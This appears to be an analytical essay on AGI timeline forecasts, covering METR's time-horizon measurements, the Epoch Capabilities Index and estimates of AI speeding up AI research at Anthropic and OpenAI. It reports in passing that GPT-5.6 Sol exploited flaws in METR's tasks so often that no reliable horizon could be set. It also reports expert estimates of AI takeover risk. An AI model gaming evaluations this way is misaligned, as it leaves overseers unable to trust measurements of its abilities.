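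Musk has pushed back his forecast for when AI will be smarter than any single person. In late 2024 he expected this by the end of 2025. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he expected it by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He moved his forecast earlier in November 2026, when he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected, but he gave no new date.

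### Who moved in November 2026

Several people brought their forecasts forward in November, largely because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Patel, who hosts a podcast popular with AI researchers, explained his change of mind in the most detail. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He cited METR's finding, but his main argument was based on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize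 problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI still shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as solve problems, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work. AI already has persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which may therefore be enough. This is a good argument, but the comparison leaves out the difficulty of checking results. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas the only way to check a new training method may be an expensive training run.

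Patel's change of mind carries some extra weight because he had publicly argued the other side. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for the previous year and a half that models were less productive because they lacked basic abilities to learn. He still thinks so, but no longer expects this gap to delay the automation of AI research.

Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, said in the interview that a once hypothetical risk was now severe over the next 6 to 12 months. He put the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies continued at full speed. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes these forecasts as a response to METR's report. The mathematician Olle Häggström also revised his forecast, and now thinks that "monumentally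 transformative things may well happen within months rather than years". His *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) cites recent events and the Christiano interview as reasons.

These changes in forecasts are not independent. Patel worked on his essay with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which also moved its forecast dates earlier after METR's report. Patel then interviewed Christiano, and the interview influenced Häggström. For a reader who has already taken METR's finding into account, each person who cites it is not a further reason to change their forecast.

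Christiano and Patel also use "superintelligence" for different events. Christiano means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of controlling. Patel means AI at least as good as the best experts in every field. This definition is less demanding than Christiano's and close to the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI. Christiano could therefore give Patel's event more than a one-in-three chance of happening within a year without contradicting himself.

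Mowshowitz changed his forecast less, and complained that people should have changed theirs months earlier, when the companies described their own progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but his *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that others drew too much from them. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this automation is coming, but doubt that it would quickly produce AI that excels in every other field, where useful data may be slow to collect. METR's evidence has no bearing on that doubt, so it should change these sceptics' forecasts much less than it changed Patel's.

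### Inside knowledge and money

People usually listen to company leaders because these leaders see models and test results before anyone else. Seeing an unreleased model helps them predict what the public will be using in six months, but helps little with predicting 2035. Their early access is therefore a stronger reason to take seriously Amodei's warning about 2027 than his belief, also in the September essay, that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years.

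The usual reason to discount company leaders' predictions is that they raise money on expectations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and he based his shorter forecast partly on its progress.

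The simplest version of this suspicion does not easily explain why these leaders now ask for limits on their own products. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he found the conclusion hard to accept. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation. Still, warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertises its capabilities. A general slowdown would also hurt the leading company least, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic.

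Many people at these companies seem to believe what their leaders say. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Such statements are decent evidence that these beliefs are sincere but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to take jobs building it.

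How far to discount a leader depends on how likely the leader would be to make the same prediction if it were false. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2029 a 25% chance, and a chief executive then predicts it. If executives would do so 90% of the time when AGI really is that close, and 60% of the time when it isn't, the reader's new estimate is

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 33%

If they would make a false prediction only 20% of the time, the answer is 60%. Nobody knows the true rates, although leaders' past predictions give some idea. The same reasoning suggests paying more attention to changes in a forecast than to its date. Hassabis had much the same reasons to impress investors in June as in October, so those reasons might explain why his forecast is early, but they don't explain well why it became earlier.

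METR's report mattered for a similar reason. Mowshowitz asked why anyone needed it to believe what the companies were already saying about their own pace, and a good answer is that METR does not sell the models.

Critics with long timelines have interests too. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that takes a different approach from today's language models, and the company is worth more if those models reach a dead end. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning, and he writes books and a newsletter about the failings of current AI. Marc Benioff, who has called talk of AGI "hypnosis", runs Salesforce, which sells office software that capable AI might replace. Gizmodo also lists Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, as a sceptic because he called the pursuit of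 superintelligence "absurd", though that remark is about whether to build it and doesn't imply a date.

The critics' claims also vary in how easily they could be proved wrong. LeCun's claim is about scaling up language models *alone*, but companies already combine scaling with other methods, such as training by trial and error, so he could attribute any success to those methods. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated "about a decade", partly because AI agents could not keep learning on the job or use computers well. Progress on those problems can be checked, although his estimate, like Hassabis' "two to three years", has no probability attached. Karpathy also made his remark before most of the evidence that changed people's views in November appeared, so it is unfair to present it as an answer to them.

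Marcus did better by making a bet. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery. Marcus bet that AI would not manage eight of them by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. No company leader in the table has offered a prediction with a date, a threshold and independent judges.

Financial interests do not always predict how soon someone expects AGI. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments to help AI automate work, yet his median forecast for full automation is 2040. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.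 Both thought the difference fairly small, and both wanted governments to prepare. Erdil also predicted that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so one of the two forecasts should look considerably worse by the end of 2027.

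## Extrapolating measured AI capability

Trend extrapolation starts from test results instead of opinions. A forecaster measures what AI could do at several dates, fits a line to the results and works out when the line will reach a level that matters. The best-known trend is in METR's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a given success rate. The AI Futures Project uses it to set some of the numbers in its model and, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

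### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark as passed or failed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with two collections of tasks and 66 new shorter ones. To measure each task's length, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

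An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the length, the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))]

For each AI, the fit estimates *h*, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and *β*, which sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

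*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread on METR's results, reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

Time horizons are averages over very different tasks, so a task's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

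*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grew longer by *h*, the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of *h*. For GPT-5, this would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above the measured 25 minutes.

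The choice of curve matters more at high reliability. GPT-5's 99% horizon is about two minutes on the half-life curve and about 30 seconds on the logistic curve. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although anyone deciding whether to leave an AI unsupervised would probably want that number most. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

### How fast the horizon is growing

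Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates support a speed-up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculated from those results that horizons were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

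The larger set soon ran short of hard tasks too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When an AI passes most of the tasks, few results are left for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's podcast interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

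Cheating makes measured time horizons even less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tasks so often that METR could not settle on a figure. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, has the newest measurement. It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is again about 3.6 months.

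METR has enough long tasks again, but Faisal reports that the human completion times in the new set are mostly estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already had this problem, with measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Paying several specialists to spend a week or a month on each task is expensive, and the cost rises as AI improves.

Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons much more than they affect the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays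 the same.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. If METR's time estimates are too high mainly for the longest tasks, growth is slower than it looks. But METR may have given its harder tasks to its strongest professionals, who would finish them faster than ordinary professionals, and in that case growth would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

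### From a trend to a date

If the horizon is now *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, the time it needs to reach a target *H* is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*₀)

Suppose the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026 and the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours. The target is 645 times longer, or 9.3 doublings away. Reaching it takes 37 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 65 months if it doubles every seven. The table adds two other targets, and a third column in which the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

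| Target for the 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | 4 months at first, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | April 2028 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2031 | June 2028 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | August 2030 | October 2033 | October 2028 |

The starting point matters least. If the true horizon in May 2026 was half as long, every date in the first column would be only four months later. The doubling time and the target matter far more, and there is no agreed value for the target.

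A work-year is a popular target because few jobs include a single task longer than that. A lower target might be enough, since an AI that can reliably finish month-long tasks could perhaps split a year-long project into months. But people who work on a project for a year answer to a manager, work with colleagues and change the plan when circumstances change. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a 2,000-hour horizon on them might not be enough. More modestly, Sarma and colleagues would treat AI that completes multiweek software projects by itself as a signal to rethink forecasts of a distant AGI. The November results are close to that level, at least at 50% reliability.

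The horizon also covers only a narrow range of work, whereas AGI has to match people at most cognitive work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon for some necessary kind of work is 1,000 times shorter than the one for software, it needs ten doublings to reach software's current level, which would take over three years even at the four-month pace.

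### Whether growth is faster than exponential

AGI arguably has an infinite horizon. If an AI can do whatever people can do, it can complete a task no matter how long the task would take them. If so, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before AGI arrives, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. In the last column of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

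This argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when the speedup begins, which could be now or only when horizons reach decades. The timing is also sensitive to the assumed rate. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40.

METR compared several curves for the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which is one kind of faster-than-exponential curve. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread called its 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which passed four hours at the end of 2025.

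Growth since then has clearly been faster than in METR's original trend, but a single step up to a faster exponential would look much the same as continuing acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the speed-up to the growth of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which could expand quickly because it started from a small share of companies' computing budgets. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share was large. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far. It also matches the estimate from early in the year, so public models give little sign that doubling times are still getting shorter.

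### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who distrusts one set of software tasks can use many tests at once. The difficulty is that benchmarks come and go, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a way to put nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and looks for the values that best explain all the known scores. In its simplest form the model's expected score is

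score = 1 / [1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))]

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, except that difficulty comes from the scores of other AIs and not from human times.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose an old model scores 90% on school maths, a new one scores 30% on research maths, and a third scores 95% on school maths and 10% on research maths. The third model beats the old one on school maths and loses to the new one on research maths, so the new model ranks highest despite scoring only 30%.

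The index also shows faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's internal version of the index also shows the more recent speed-up that METR reported.

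The evidence that AI progress accelerated in 2024 is good but narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Those subjects are best suited to reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. The slower rate before the acceleration is also partly based on scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain. The exact month deserves little weight because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, its method looks for a single break, whereas real accelerations may be gradual.

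An index score is harder to turn into a forecast than a time horizon. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, but nobody knows what score would amount to AGI. A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on which measure a chart uses.

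In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it does not explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

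Lewis's objection still allows extrapolation. A trend that has been linear for years on some scale may well stay linear, and a forecaster can reasonably use it to predict next year's score. But the trend does not support the further inference from that score to "AGI".

### Saturation and contamination

Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. On the S-shaped curve, a gain in capability that lifts a score from 50% to 88% would lift a score of 95% only to 99%, and a few questions with wrong answer keys could hide that difference. Progress on an old test therefore seems to slow down even when capability is improving as fast as before.

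*Contamination* has the opposite effect. It happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it couldn't work out. Even without a leak, companies choose training methods that raise scores on well-known tests. Both make progress look faster than it is, and both probably get worse as a test gets older and more famous.

The usual defences are to keep questions secret or to keep replacing them. Some benchmarks add new questions every month, and others generate them during the test. METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only through services that agree to store no data. A leak in any one test has little effect on the Epoch index, because it combines scores from nearly 40. That doesn't protect the index if companies are training for most of the tests at once.

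### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Keeping the tasks secret does not help if they are unlike real work. METR's tasks have exact success criteria and need no background knowledge, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, not someone who knows the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

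Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have made some progress on the design task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

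Epoch AI found a similar gap on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models these tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index.

Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal reports Naam's 80% horizons for this work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR had not measured these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch index, which adds another source of error.

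Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of requests cannot succeed, for reasons such as missing files, the AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach the 80% success rate that an 80% horizon requires. If 20% cannot succeed, it has to complete all of the others. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, but an office has no reason to. Impossible requests could therefore explain some of the 33-fold gap, although METR's and Hong's results make it hard to believe that they explain all of it.

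The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 20 months later than on the benchmark if horizons double every four months, or about three years later if they double every seven. METR's follow-up research gives some support for a stable gap, because horizons in other fields start from different levels but grow at similar rates. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation did. If that continued, the dates in the table would be far too early for real work, and no fixed delay would correct them. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but OpenAI and Google could settle the question by publishing the same figures regularly for another year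 or two.

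## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Test scores show how fast AI has improved, but a forecaster also needs to know whether that pace will last. If AI already does much of the research that improves it, each better model helps build the next one sooner, and extending the past trend gives dates that are too late. The past trend is a better guide if people still do all the hard parts of the research.

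This is why a single measurement from one company changed so many forecasts in November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had already worked out how he would react to such evidence in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. At the time, he thought an automated coder was about four years away. If he came to believe that AI made Anthropic's staff four times faster, he would cut that estimate to about 1.3 years. Nearly all of the change would come from learning that AI was already closer to the milestone than he had thought.

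*Uplift* is how many times faster people do their own work with AI than without it. *Acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. If AI help for researchers is the only thing that has changed, acceleration is smaller than uplift, because progress also requires computing power to run experiments and train the finished model. For example, a company's researchers could work five times faster while its rate of AI progress only doubles.

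Uplift has several meanings. Greenblatt defines it as the speedup, *X*, at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having everyone do everything, including meetings and thinking, *X* times faster without AI. Asking staff how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI gives a higher number, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

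### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

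METR's main figures come from quite different kinds of reasoning:

| METR's figure | How METR obtained it |
|---|---|
| Acceleration of about 2 | Overall judgement from all the evidence, including what the public cannot see; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Acceleration of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025, divided by its growth from March 2024 to October 2025 |
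| Acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison with other reasonable choices in the analysis |
| Acceleration of 1.4 | The same comparison with models from all developers included |
| About 80% of the acceleration due to AI | A guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain |

An acceleration of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as they had previously gained in almost two. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone can still be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

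The drop to 1.4 when all developers are included casts the most doubt on the headline estimate. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and make 1.4 the better estimate. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading. All versions of the estimate are also limited because they cover well-specified tasks on benchmarks that the best models have nearly saturated.

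METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR also found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

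Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it depends on companies for future access, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. However, the result is less likely to be wishful thinking because METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

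### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a rate of improvement in overall capabilities twice that of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. The automation of AI research must also be a plausible cause.

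Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty. Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

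Anthropic changed its position within days. Early in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, it said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and should not count as a second measurement that agrees with METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

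### Converting uplift into acceleration

To judge whether AI could have caused an acceleration of 1.9, one has to know how much uplift that would take. Greenblatt's model gives an answer in two steps. If *U* is uplift and *C* is the computing power available for experiments, relative to its usual trend, then the speed of research on better algorithms is

*R* = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Doubling only one of them helps much less, since faster researchers soon have to queue for computers. Greenblatt also assumes that better algorithms produce about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third. Uplift affects only the algorithms, so the overall acceleration is

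*A* = (2/3) × *R* + 1/3

If experimental compute stays on trend, an uplift of 4 makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress overall about 1.75 times as fast. An uplift of 1.3 makes progress only 1.1 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3.

The model is simple, and Greenblatt is unsure of its numbers. He thinks the exponent on uplift could plausibly be 0.7 or 0.3 instead of his preferred 0.55. In the model, an acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 4.7 with an exponent of 0.55, 3.4 with 0.7, and 17 with 0.3.

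Cotra uses a similar calculation but gets a higher requirement. She estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers and experimental compute matter equally, uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Uplift also has to keep rising to maintain the new pace, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, an effect that Greenblatt's formula leaves out. She suggests that the necessary uplift might be about 10 after some months of fast progress.

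Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli finds that an uplift of 7 gives an acceleration of about 1.6, but the formula as written gives 2.3. His figure is presumably lower because he used a version of the model in which later ideas are harder to find.

### What researchers report about themselves

In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4. By October the median had reached 12, in informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji. Cotra notes that 12 is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 10 that her calculation requires.

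METR has experimental evidence that people misjudge their own uplift, which weakens the agreement as evidence. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date because it involved much weaker models. METR (2026) described a follow-up in which tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits. These figures are probably too low, because the study was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers had become unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without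 AI. As a result, METR's best method for measuring uplift no longer worked well at a time when uplift was becoming important.

Surveys are easier to run, but their results depend on the wording. METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and about value, meaning what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. Respondents reported that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. A person may write three times as much code in a day without doing three times as much useful work. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse.

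Tadepalli suspects that the way Anthropic asks the question also inflates the answer. Someone who reports being "12x" as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%, which is the same thing. He says his review of METR's report took eight hours with AI and would have taken a full week without it. That is a fivefold uplift on that job, but he does not think it applies to his work in general.

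### Estimating uplift from code

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate AI's uplift without self-reports. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated the uplift this implied if AI helped only with code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, research output in the standard economic model he used grows with the square root of code output, so the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

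The estimate depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other parts of research, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 over the range that Kwa finds most plausible. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who still wrote eight times as much of it must have become far faster at coding, which also freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they must have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output.

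The quality of the code is a bigger problem. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and in METR's 2025 trial developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value in that range, and for AI helping less with high-stakes code, lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also be producing code they barely need. Kwa says colleagues at METR have used AI to build tools such as a viewer for the dependencies between tasks in a project, which nobody would have written by hand. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, although others at METR disagree.

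Greenblatt's spring estimate was much lower, about 1.55 for Anthropic as a whole. In *My picture of the present in AI* he had put the figure for research engineering alone at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. He made these estimates before METR's November findings, which showed more acceleration than he had predicted, so his uplift figures may also have been too low. But even Kwa's 2.5 gives an acceleration of only about 1.4 in Greenblatt's formula. Either uplift rose a lot between the spring and October, or something else contributed to the 1.9.

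### OpenAI's measurements

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* the company's statement that agents now do three days' work for every day that a human researcher works. This measures activity, and OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

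OpenAI published the next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. The company estimated that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

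Doubling the agents' success rate speeds up research by much less than a factor of two. Suppose tasks of this length take up a fifth of a researcher's time, and agents complete half of them without supervision. That saves a tenth of the researcher's time, which speeds up research by a factor of about 1.11. The agents' failures also take up time, because someone has to notice them. The trend in success rates could still understate the agents' improvement, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as their tools get better.

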